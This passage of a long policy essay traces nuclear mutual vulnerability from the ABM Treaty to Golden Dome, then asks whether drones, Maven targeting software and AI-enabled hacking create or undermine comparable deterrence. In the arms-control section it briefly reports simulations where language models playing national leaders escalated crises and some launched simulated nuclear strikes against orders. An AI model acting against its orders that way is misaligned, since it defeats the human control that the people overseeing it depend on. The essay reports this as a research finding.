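- New technology can make a safe arsenal unsafe.
- A government that wrongly thinks it is ahead may stand firm in a crisis, while one that rightly believes in stalemate gives way. Leaders therefore have a reason to seem unconvinced by MAD.

Green also thinks American leaders used treaties to steer the arms race. They doubted that their political system would let them match the Soviet Union in numbers of weapons, so they sought to cap those numbers and did not restrict the technologies in which they led, such as MIRVs.

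In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer finds much the same thinking in Nixon's Pentagon. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to produce far better interceptors than the Soviet Union could build. But Congress would not pay for many of them yet, so Laird and Packard wanted a treaty to limit the Soviet programme in the meantime. Late in the talks they even proposed putting interceptors, thousands in all, beside every American missile silo while limiting the Soviet Union to its one site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger thought the Soviets would never agree.

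Officials who wanted a future advantage could support the final treaty because it let the United States keep a working site, continue research on new kinds of defence, and leave on six months' notice. Officials who thought missile defence inherently dangerous were more concerned with the present, and could support the treaty because it imposed strict limits at once.

A third group, centered on the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, thought that accepting vulnerability had been a mistake. Spring (1998), in *Executive Summary*, a digest of a longer paper on the ABM Treaty, argued that the treaty had turned MAD into law, on the "illogical notion" that leaving Americans exposed made them safer. Spring wanted 650 interceptors on 22 Navy ships, and later interceptors and lasers in space. Savelyev (1992), in *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, also wanted to drop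 the treaty but gave nearly the opposite history. He argued that neither country had ever followed the theory of strategic stability, since both had put many warheads on missiles in fixed silos, which a country following the theory would not have done.

Savelyev's history fits the weapons better than Spring's does, but his case for defences is weaker. He argued that once both sides had cut their arsenals, an attacker would use up most of its missiles trying to destroy the other side's silos, and interceptors would make that harder still. The victim's interceptors would have this effect, but the attacker's interceptors would have to stop only the few missiles that survived. Smaller arsenals make this problem worse, because the same number of interceptors can stop a larger share of the retaliation. Savelyev's answer was that Russia and America were no longer enemies, and the objection would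 not have mattered much if that had lasted.

### Plans for fighting a nuclear war

In 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which told the military to prepare limited nuclear strikes against military targets. The plans would at first spare Soviet cities and national leaders, giving Moscow a reason to spare American cities and end the war. President Carter's "countervailing strategy" of 1980 went further, aiming to persuade Soviet leaders that they could not win a nuclear war of any size. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, a history of American nuclear policy, dates the period of assured destruction from 1964 to 1973, ending about a year after the ABM Treaty took effect.

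These doctrines are evidence that Washington had not accepted MAD, but weaker evidence than they seem. Jervis's claim was about what a war would do to both countries, and planning limited strikes does not change that. Some of the plans also would not have worked as described. Scott Sagan, who reviewed Green's book, writes that the officers who drew up the targets defined "city" so narrowly that a strike meant to spare the cities would have destroyed all of them. Civilian officials discovered this only in the 1980s. When Carter's officials promoted the countervailing strategy, the Joint Chiefs complained that they lacked the forces to carry it out.

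Sagan also thinks Green picked the wrong target, because Jervis and his allies were giving advice and knew that Washington was ignoring it. Green replies that they assumed there was no sensible alternative, so their advice loses much of its force if officials had good reasons to compete. He has a point, but good reasons to compete do not show that either side had escaped vulnerability. Green thinks the United States came close to escaping nuclear stalemate during the Cold War but did not.

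The weapons mattered more than the doctrines. By American estimates, the Soviet Union kept 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles in 1980. The United States kept only 24 percent on land-based missiles and 50 percent on submarines. American analysts thought as many as 650 Soviet land-based missiles could survive a first strike. Cameron puts the true figure in 1979 at about 300, and more accurate American missiles were coming.

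Soviet officials were frightened. Austin Long, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, cites a 1980s memorandum in which a senior adviser to the Soviet Ministry of Defence estimated that Soviet land-based missiles could hit only 80 targets in retaliation, not the required 200. Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, ordered his intelligence services to look for signs of an American surprise attack. The Soviet Union also built Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that could allow a launch without a further order if Soviet leaders had switched it on beforehand.

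Eighty targets is still a large number, since about 40 one-megaton warheads could kill a fifth of Americans. If the 80 targets had been cities, probably no American president would have accepted retaliation on that scale. So mutual vulnerability very likely persisted while Soviet leaders lost confidence in it, a dangerous combination in a crisis.

### Reagan's shield and the "broad" reading

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find ways of stopping missiles, partly from space. He contrasted "stability through offensive threat" with "a truly lasting stability" that defences might one day provide. No American president had rejected mutual vulnerability so openly since the treaty. Andropov replied that the United States was trying to take away the Soviet ability to retaliate, which would enable an American first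 strike.

Reagan also had a legal problem, since the treaty barred developing or testing defences based in space. In April 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) set out a way round this:

1. Article II describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.
2. The ban in Article V therefore covers only those 1972 technologies.
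3. A separate agreed statement deals with systems based on "other physical principles". It says that if the parties create such systems, they will discuss limits on them.
4. A country cannot create something without developing and testing it, so the treaty must allow both.

That October the Reagan administration adopted a similar argument, which became known as the "broad" reading. Garthoff had suggested the word "currently" so that the treaty would cover future inventions, but the administration's lawyers used it to argue that the treaty did not cover them.

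The broad reading had some support. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, told the Senate in 1972 that the treaty did not prohibit development work on lasers. Defenders of the stricter reading answered that he meant lasers at fixed sites on land, which Article V does not cover. The argument was much weaker on deployment. The secretary of state had told the Senate in writing that the treaty would not permit anyone to deploy such systems, and Smith later called this the only fair interpretation.

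The dispute had little practical effect. Reagan said that SDI would stay within the stricter reading for the time being, and Maurer notes that the new technologies were not ready to test or deploy anyway. Reagan had rejected the idea behind the ABM Treaty, but it restricted him little while he had nothing to deploy, and it was still in force when he left office in 1989.

### Two meanings of "stability"

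The two governments were also negotiating over offensive weapons, in talks that led to the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991. Both said they wanted strategic stability, but Cameron argues that each used the phrase to justify what it already wanted.

In the early 1970s, most Americans who used the phrase favoured mutual vulnerability. Nixon, who privately doubted the idea, did not use the phrase in his speeches on the talks. Critics of the talks, such as Paul Nitze, then began using it to describe the danger from large Soviet missiles. Reagan's officials adopted it in 1982, when a popular movement to freeze nuclear weapons was threatening their defence budget. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Reagan he needed a dramatic proposal to "put you on the side of the Angels".

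The American definition of stability focused on the Soviet SS-18, a heavy missile that carried ten warheads and sat in a fixed silo. This had some merit, because such a missile is both a threat and a tempting target. But the definition left out the new American Trident II submarine missile, which was also becoming accurate enough to destroy silos. The Soviet definition was closer to Schelling's, since it aimed to protect each side's ability to retaliate by limiting missile defences and accurate new weapons. It also protected the Soviet Union's 308 SS-18s and restricted the weapons in which America led.

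Cameron compares the opening positions of 1985 with the treaty that the two governments signed six years later:

| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | No new limits | New limits, tied to any cuts in missiles | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Deeper cuts than for other weapons | No special cuts | SS-18s cut from 308 to 154 |
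| Cruise missiles at sea | No limits | Ban if the range exceeds 600 km | Separate pledge of no more than 880 nuclear ones each, without inspections |
| Cruise missiles on bombers | Allowed | Ban if the range exceeds 600 km | Allowed, with each bomber counted as carrying fewer than it could |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allowed | Allowed, with up to 1,100 warheads |

Mobile missiles were the only issue on which the Soviet Union clearly won. They are hard to find, so by the usual theory they should make both sides safer. American officials admitted privately that such missiles were more likely to survive an attack, but they objected to them partly because the United States had no effective way to target them. That objection is hard to reconcile with American acceptance of vulnerability.

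Moscow also gave up its demand that any cut in missiles come with new limits on defences. It kept only a unilateral statement that it might leave START I if the United States left the ABM Treaty. START I nominally capped each side at 6,000 warheads, but Soviet analysts calculated that its rules would allow the United States to deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400.

In June 1990, while the talks were still going on, Gorbachev and the first President Bush issued the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (text from the American Presidency Project). They agreed to reduce the concentration of warheads on missiles, favour weapons likely to survive an attack and "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". This is the nearest the two governments came to jointly adopting the theory of crisis stability.

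The 1990 statement was vaguer about defences. It called for "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses", which Moscow could take as support for the ABM Treaty and Washington as room for SDI. It did not mention mutual vulnerability. When Gorbachev proposed "a new concept of strategic stability" to Bush the following year, Bush responded to his points one by one but ignored the concept.

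Cameron concludes that the language of stability had little independent effect on the outcome. He is probably right about the Americans, but Gorbachev seems to have believed in it. In May 1987 Gorbachev told the Politburo that no enemy would attack a country that could inflict unacceptable damage in return, and that counting rifle against rifle would mean forgetting about socialism. He knew he was giving away more than he got, but according to Michael Krepon, a historian Cameron quotes, he didn't believe in the value of what he was giving away.

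The strongest evidence that a superpower leader accepted vulnerability comes from Gorbachev, whose side lost most of the argument. But he also badly needed to spend less on weapons, and by 1991 he was hoping for Western financial aid. Nobody can say how much he would have conceded if the Soviet economy had been healthy.

### The withdrawal of 2002

By the late 1990s many of the Americans who wanted a military advantage thought that interceptors were ready for serious testing. They also pointed to the growing missile programmes of smaller hostile countries, such as North Korea. President Clinton tried to amend the ABM Treaty to allow a limited defence, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice under the withdrawal clause, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Maurer sees this as the natural result of the 1972 compromise, because some of the treaty's American supporters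 had always meant to leave once the technology improved.

In the short run, Russia did not build more missiles, although McNamara's theory of action and reaction implied that it would. In May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration on a "new strategic relationship", reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Joint Declaration on New Strategic Relationship*, and a treaty to cut each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. This supports Spring's earlier argument that the ABM Treaty did not restrain offensive weapons.

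It is weaker support than it looks, because Russia was poor and the American defence was small, so Moscow had little reason to hurry. Russia did respond over time. In 2018 Putin revealed a working version of a nuclear-armed torpedo that could cross an ocean, which Soviet leaders had considered as an answer to SDI. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia also abandoned START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, a Russian contributor counts the ABM Treaty among the cornerstones of the arms reductions that began in 1991.

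### New START, a limit without the promise

In 2010, eight years after the ABM Treaty ended, the United States and Russia signed New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The treaty did not restrict the number of interceptors, which shows that limits on offensive weapons do not require a written promise to stay vulnerable. In the preamble, the two countries recognised that offensive and defensive weapons affect each other, and stated that the defences of the time did not undermine either side's offensive forces.

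That statement was accurate. The United States then had about 30 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles. If it had launched a first strike that destroyed nine-tenths of Russia's 1,550 warheads, Russia would have had 155 left, and 125 of those would have landed even if all 30 interceptors had hit. Neither government had to promise to stay vulnerable, because neither could do much to reduce its vulnerability for years.

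Russia worried that there might later be more interceptors and that they might work better. Cameron notes that Russia has insisted ever since that any successor to New START must also cover missile defences, accurate conventional weapons and weapons in space. The United States wanted to limit the talks to nuclear weapons. So New START shows that two rivals can cap their arsenals without agreeing to remain vulnerable, at least while defences are poor. It also left the dispute over defences to the next negotiation, which never produced a treaty.

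### After February 2026

New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the existing arsenal might be too small now that China is building up. Neither reason is that Russia or the United States had become invulnerable to the other's retaliation.

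The United States, however, is trying again to defend its territory. In January 2025 President Trump announced the programme now called Golden Dome. Earlier American defences against long-range missiles were meant to stop small arsenals such as North Korea's, and officials relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. Trump's order calls for defence against attacks by major powers as well, partly with interceptors in space. Russia can still add warheads and decoys, as McNamara expected it to in the 1960s, and can use weapons such as the torpedo that no missile shield would stop. But whether or not the programme works, it is good evidence that the United States has not accepted vulnerability, because a government content to rely on retaliation would not need it.

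The US government has also returned to the language of 1974. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to keep a war between great powers from escalating out of control.

China is the harder case. Few of its missiles could reach major American cities in 2016, but it has since built more than 100 new silos, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile in the Pacific, only its third such test there since the 1980s. As its forces grow, an American first strike becomes less likely to prevent serious retaliation. Washington remains reluctant to acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* leaves open whether the United States will ever explicitly base its forces, including its missile defences, on mutual vulnerability.

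Green best explains the reluctance. The United States has promised to help defend places close to China, and China probably cares more about them than Americans do. In a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might expect Washington to give way first. Nuclear superiority is one way to make up for this imbalance, so admitting it is gone would weaken the promise. Green notes that Charles Glaser, a leading advocate of accepting vulnerability, also favours ending the American commitment to Taiwan. In Gavin's roundtable, Glaser tells those who want to keep competing that a country gains little from being somewhat less exposed than its rival if it would still suffer terribly in a war.

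China is unwilling to accept limits because its arsenal is still much smaller than the American or Russian one, and a cap at present levels would make the gap permanent.

Equal numbers are also harder to agree on with three large nuclear powers. Suppose the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China together, in case it has to fight both, and Russia insists on as many as the United States and China together. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. If each country asks only whether enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate, all three can be satisfied at once. A three-way limit would therefore probably need something closer to accepting vulnerability than the two-way treaties did. Perry World House doubts that the model of the superpower treaties can work for three countries.

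### Do limits need acceptance?

Since 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have almost certainly been able to destroy each other. They signed all their arms control treaties while both were vulnerable, so there is no case of two rivals limiting nuclear weapons after one had escaped vulnerability.

A government can agree to cap its arsenal without accepting its vulnerability, even while spending heavily to reduce it. Reagan pursued SDI while his officials negotiated START, and George W. Bush agreed to cut warheads just before leaving the ABM Treaty.

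Governments have been much less willing to limit the means of escaping vulnerability than to cap total warheads. A country that is confident it can retaliate gives up little by accepting a cap, and it remains free to make its missiles more accurate, track enemy submarines or build interceptors. Only the ABM Treaty closed off an escape route for decades, and it lasted while interceptors were poor. START II would have restricted some of the weapons best suited to a first strike, but it collapsed along with the ABM Treaty. These are only a few cases, and Russia may have welcomed the excuse to abandon START II, which would have hurt it more than the United States. Still, a government that has not accepted vulnerability has an obvious reason to resist limits on technologies that might let it escape.

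Gorbachev came to believe that extra weapons were worthless, and the Americans, who did not, got most of what they wanted from him. His experience suggests that a government that has privately accepted vulnerability may prefer to hide it until the bargaining is over. Washington's public refusal to acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China is therefore only weak evidence of what American officials believe.

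## Do AI weapons and military software create a shared vulnerability? 2015 to 2026

Armed forces now use AI mainly to guide drones and other weapons, help commanders choose targets, and break into computer networks. Any of these uses could in principle leave two rivals exposed to each other, as nuclear missiles did. One way to check is to ask whether each use meets the four conditions that made nuclear vulnerability worth accepting: each side can do unacceptable harm even after being struck first, neither can afford a way to escape the vulnerability, both can see that it exists, and extra weapons add little.

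Most of the evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The case is lopsided because Iran has no nuclear weapons and its missiles reach only about 2,000 kilometres. The war is therefore evidence of what AI weapons and military software do in use, but much weaker evidence of how two equals would fare.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon picks and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Most drones don't do this. Iran's Shahed drones, for example, generally fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch. Autonomy would mostly let similar cheap aircraft find and attack moving targets and keep working when the enemy jams the operator's signal.

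On the first day of the war, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets and Israel more than 750, and the attack killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran could still retaliate, and by the fourth day it had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, a tally by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* explains that cheap drones let a country keep up the pressure while it saves its better missiles.

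The harm was far less than a nuclear attack would cause. Some Gulf states reported shooting down 80 to 90 percent of what Iran fired at them. At those rates, 200 to 400 of the 2,000 drones would have got through, enough to damage oil installations but far short of the loss of a fifth of a population. The United States and Israel attacked even though they knew that Iran had the largest stock of ballistic missiles in the Middle East.

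Defenders have not found a cheap way to escape this vulnerability. Gulf countries were reportedly running low on interceptors within three weeks. In July the chairman of the Joint Chiefs privately warned President Trump that shortages could make it harder to protect American forces and allies, according to American press reports relayed in Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026). But defenders already use helicopters and small purpose-built interceptors against drones, and if these become cheap enough, a rich country may be able to buy enough of them to escape the vulnerability.

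Rivals have a poor view of each other's weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, gives a range of 2,500 to 6,000 for the number of missiles Iran had before the war, although several intelligence services had been watching for decades. Drones are smaller and easier to hide, and their autonomy is harder still to see because it is software. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of why past weapons limits succeeded or failed, note that a "smart" missile can look the same as a "dumb" one. They suggest that governments worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, much as some Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. Such a ban would be easier to check, but armies now depend on these drones and would give up a lot.

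The last condition fails most clearly. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1,000 interceptors and each has a 90% chance of stopping one drone. If the enemy sends 500 drones, about 50 get through, and if it sends 1,000, about 100 do. If it sends 2,000, the defender runs out of interceptors after the first 1,000, and about 1,100 get through. Doubling the attack from 1,000 to 2,000 drones therefore multiplies the damage by about eleven, while doubling the warheads in McNamara's calculation added far less.

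### What the Maven figures show

The best-known military AI is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. AI models scan satellite and drone footage and draw a yellow box around possible targets. A person checks the label. The software combines the detection with other intelligence, from 179 sources in 2024, and compares the aircraft or missiles that could make the strike by time, distance and fuel. An officer can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, let users ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

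Officials credit Maven with a large part in the opening attack on Iran. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not say which earlier campaign it used for comparison. Exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide better evidence. In them, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

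The famous first-day figure is weaker evidence than it looks because, as CSIS notes, American forces were working through a target list that had existed for a long time. After the tenth day, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, by the White House's count, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If choosing targets had been the main limit, faster software should have kept the pace up. But aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, long-range missiles were scarce, and officers had to find and check new targets as the old list ran out.

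So Maven probably saved a great deal of staff time and helped coordinate an unusually large opening attack, but how much of the 1,000 it accounts for is unknown. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing The Washington Post, describes AI as part of the reason for the total.

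Speed does not improve the information either. On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by the count in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A preliminary military assessment found that American maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Officials told reporters that human error was the more likely cause, but people have less time to notice that an entry is years out of date when a system works through a list quickly.

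### Targeting software against the four conditions

Targeting software makes other weapons more effective but harms nobody by itself. It most helps the side that attacks first, because a target list is most useful before the enemy has moved anything.

Even so, it did not disarm Iran. About a month into the war, American sources told Reuters that a third of Iran's arsenal was gone and another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried. If those shares hold for the missiles, between about 800 and 2,000 were untouched. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Had even a few of the surviving missiles carried nuclear warheads, probably no American president would have started the war. (Whether AI could find a nuclear power's submarines and mobile launchers is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

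A country that fears this software can hide, move its forces, build decoys or get software of its own. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that both sides in Ukraine use AI to select targets. RUSI, a British defence institute, lists China, Russia and the United Kingdom among the other users in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. This leaves rivals racing each other rather than mutually vulnerable.

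Governments in this race also have trouble judging how fast their rivals' systems are. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot measure how long a staff takes to find a ship and order a strike. Governments learn this mostly from their rivals' boasts or from how the systems perform in a war.

It is less clear whether more speed keeps helping. In July 2026 Cooper recommended halting strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, partly because his forces had already hit most of the designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". These are signs of diminishing returns. But Iran had lost control of much of its airspace, and American aircraft could return the next day for any targets they missed. Against China, many of the important targets would be ships and mobile launchers that might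 be gone within minutes, so each minute saved would matter more.

### Why a limit would cost more

Cities do not get better at surviving nuclear weapons, so once a country can destroy a rival's cities several times over, another warhead adds little. But targeting software and drones have to beat an opponent who is improving too, so how much a country needs depends on what the other side has, and no fixed amount is enough.

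This does not by itself rule out a limit. If two navies each need an hour to find and hit a ship, and each would spend billions to cut that to ten minutes, both might be better off if neither did. Jervis's prisoner's dilemma describes this situation well.

Cheating would be more dangerous here than in the nuclear case. Secret extra warheads did not threaten submarines at sea, so the victim had time to protest and catch up. A navy that secretly got down to ten minutes could sink much of the other fleet before that fleet fired, and the victim might learn of the cheating only in the battle. Inspections would not help much because, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, a government could update its software after the inspectors had left far more easily than it could build more missiles.

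The leading country also has reason to refuse a cap, because it may want to keep its lead. One speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, described a "have, have-not world" and wanted the West to have abilities that others lacked. The leader would object to a cap that let its rival catch up, and the rival would object to one that froze the gap.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) thought a new technology might be easier to limit before armies came to depend on it. That chance has mostly passed for targeting software. More than 100,000 Pentagon personnel use Maven, up from about 20,000 in May 2025 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in its 2027 budget.

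### Cyber operations, the closest match

Hacking comes much closer to mutual exposure. Distance gives no protection from it, and it can damage things that matter to everyone in the country, such as electricity, water, telephones and payments.

American infrastructure is open to attack. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years, and the agencies thought they were preparing to cause disruption in a crisis or war. China denied the accusation.

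Beijing now has similar fears about its own networks. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a set of expert comments on the two leaders' 2026 summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Beijing at first suspected American hype. It then began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics stayed exposed. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, sees sharper concern in both Beijing and Washington.

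A country hit by a large cyberattack could probably retaliate with one of its own. Its hackers need little equipment and can work through servers in other countries, so cutting the country's power would not stop them the way bombing a runway stops bombers.

Escaping this vulnerability is difficult for now, because thousands of utilities run old software and many are too small to have much security staff. AI could change this, since the skill that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders find and fix them. That makes the limited release of Mythos resemble a missile defence in some ways. American organisations were repairing their own software, which is defensive, but a Chinese planner could reason that a country that had repaired its networks first would have less to fear from starting a cyberattack. The head start may be short, because in June Anthropic put a model of the same class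 on general release, though with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Triolo suggests that Washington consider including China in shared defensive use, which would help with hardening, meaning protection that makes an attack fail. This reverses the approach of 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to keep the peace by agreeing to limit their missile defenses. With software, helping a rival defend itself might calm its fears, although an American official might reasonably ask why the United States should help fix Chinese networks that it would want to threaten in a war.

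The harm from hacking levels off, as it does with warheads, because there is a limit to how much of a power grid can be shut down. But the effort does not level off in the same way, because companies fix flaws all the time and a government has to keep finding new ones just to maintain the threat it already has.

### Three objections to cyber deterrence

Nobody knows how much damage a cyberattack would do. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours. AI might make a much larger and longer attack possible, but no government has tried one against a whole country. Nuclear deterrence did not depend on guessing the damage in this way, but a leader deciding whether to go to war over Taiwan could only guess whether a cyberattack would cause a few days of disruption or leave hospitals without fuel.

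Access to a rival's network must also stay secret and may not last. A nuclear power could let its rival count its submarines and still keep them safe, but a government that reveals its access will lose it, because the rival will close the hole. The next software update may close the hole anyway, which creates pressure to use the access early in a crisis, as bombers on open runways did.

Cyberattacks are also easier to deny than missile launches. Radar can usually show where a missile came from, but hackers can work through other countries or pose as criminals. As AI puts serious hacking within reach of more groups, the list of suspects will grow, and a government may punish the wrong country or nobody.

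These objections do not seem equally strong. Deniability matters least in the most serious cases. If California lost power during a blockade of Taiwan, few people would wonder who had done it. Uncertainty about the damage can weaken deterrence, but the worst case may still deter a cautious leader. Secrecy is the hardest problem. Two governments can each know in a general way that they are exposed, and that probably makes them somewhat more cautious. But neither can show the other a threat that they could count, cap or trade away, and a treaty limiting weapons needs something like that. The general fear has not stopped the intrusions. Its main effect so far has been to give Washington and Beijing a reason to talk about AI, as a later section describes.

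### Can fear of reprisal do the work instead?

A threat can restrain a country without being able to destroy it. Scharre and Lamberth judge whether a limit on a weapon will work by how much governments want it and how practical it is. Governments weigh the weapon's military value against how horrific it is, and military value usually counts for more. A practical limit needs a clear rule, a way to check compliance and preferably few parties. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies follow the rules in wartime because they fear the enemy will reply in kind, and that legal status hardly matters. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against countries that could retaliate with it.

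That is encouraging for cyber operations, where both sides could reply in kind. But it also helped that gas was only moderately useful in battle and that "no gas" is a rule anyone can understand. Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a promise by the armies of the late nineteenth century to do without industry. A rule such as "no attacks on power stations" would be much clearer. It would restrict what governments do but not the tools they use, and each side could keep breaking into the other's networks to prepare for an attack.

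*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would be.

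Boudreaux and colleagues' history is plausible, but the treaty they chose required little of the superpowers, which kept their own arsenals. Two countries that are both vulnerable to hacking might likewise agree to keep the strongest tools away from criminals long before they limit their own. Boudreaux and colleagues also recall that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Any cap on military AI that the leading country proposes will probably meet the same suspicion.

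Critics say AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to hold, because it is useful for almost everything, private companies build it, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that the differences can be instructive, since it is useful to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defense of the analogy as a way of thinking, but it gives no reason to expect treaties.

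Nearly everyone agrees that compliance with limits on military AI would be difficult to check in practice. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give a nuclear example. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors used a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. No instrument can show that an AI model will behave as its owner promised, so Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers, and not only diplomats, to lead the work.

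They also worry that a government's own software could be dangerous. In 2024 experiments they cite, researchers had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. In 2025 tests of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. Those models are now old, and a simulation is very different from a real command post. But if the problem persists, each country would have good reason to want humans in charge on both sides. This danger is shared, but it is not mutual vulnerability, because neither side can use it to threaten the other.

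Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control. For now they favour confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications and hotlines, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting any capability.

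## AI as a way to escape nuclear retaliation, 2017 to 2026

Military AI might undo the mutual vulnerability that nuclear rivals already have, and it does not seem to give them a new one. To attack a nuclear power and escape retaliation, a country can destroy the enemy's weapons before they launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, went through all of these tasks in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and again in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. They think AI will help an attacker with each task, but probably not enough to make a disarming strike safe.

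### Hardening and hiding

A government can protect its nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology had weakened both methods, since accurate missiles threaten silos and better sensors threaten hidden weapons.

Most specialists accept the point about silos. Two RAND researchers, Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, wrote that accuracy had undermined silos long ago, which is why nuclear powers also put missiles on submarines and trucks. (The United States has no missile trucks because Americans would not put up with them on the highways.)

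The dispute is over whether nuclear forces can stay hidden. In a 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society, a group of physicists complained that Lieber and Press had not compared progress in finding these forces with progress in hiding them. Sensors were improving, but so were the means of jamming them and of attacking satellites. The objection was fair, though it does not settle whether the seekers or the hiders will win.

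### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly find submarines by listening, which they call passive sonar. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could pick out a submarine's faint pattern in recordings from thousands of underwater microphones and combine it with other clues, such as the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field or a wake that a satellite might detect. Navies could also put sensors and underwater drones in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that set out to train algorithms to track submarines better than people can.

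Publicly known progress in detecting submarines is modest. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar offers a real gain, though a small one. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find today.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviets were slow to adapt. Even so, the US never came close to being able to destroy all their submarines, and a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

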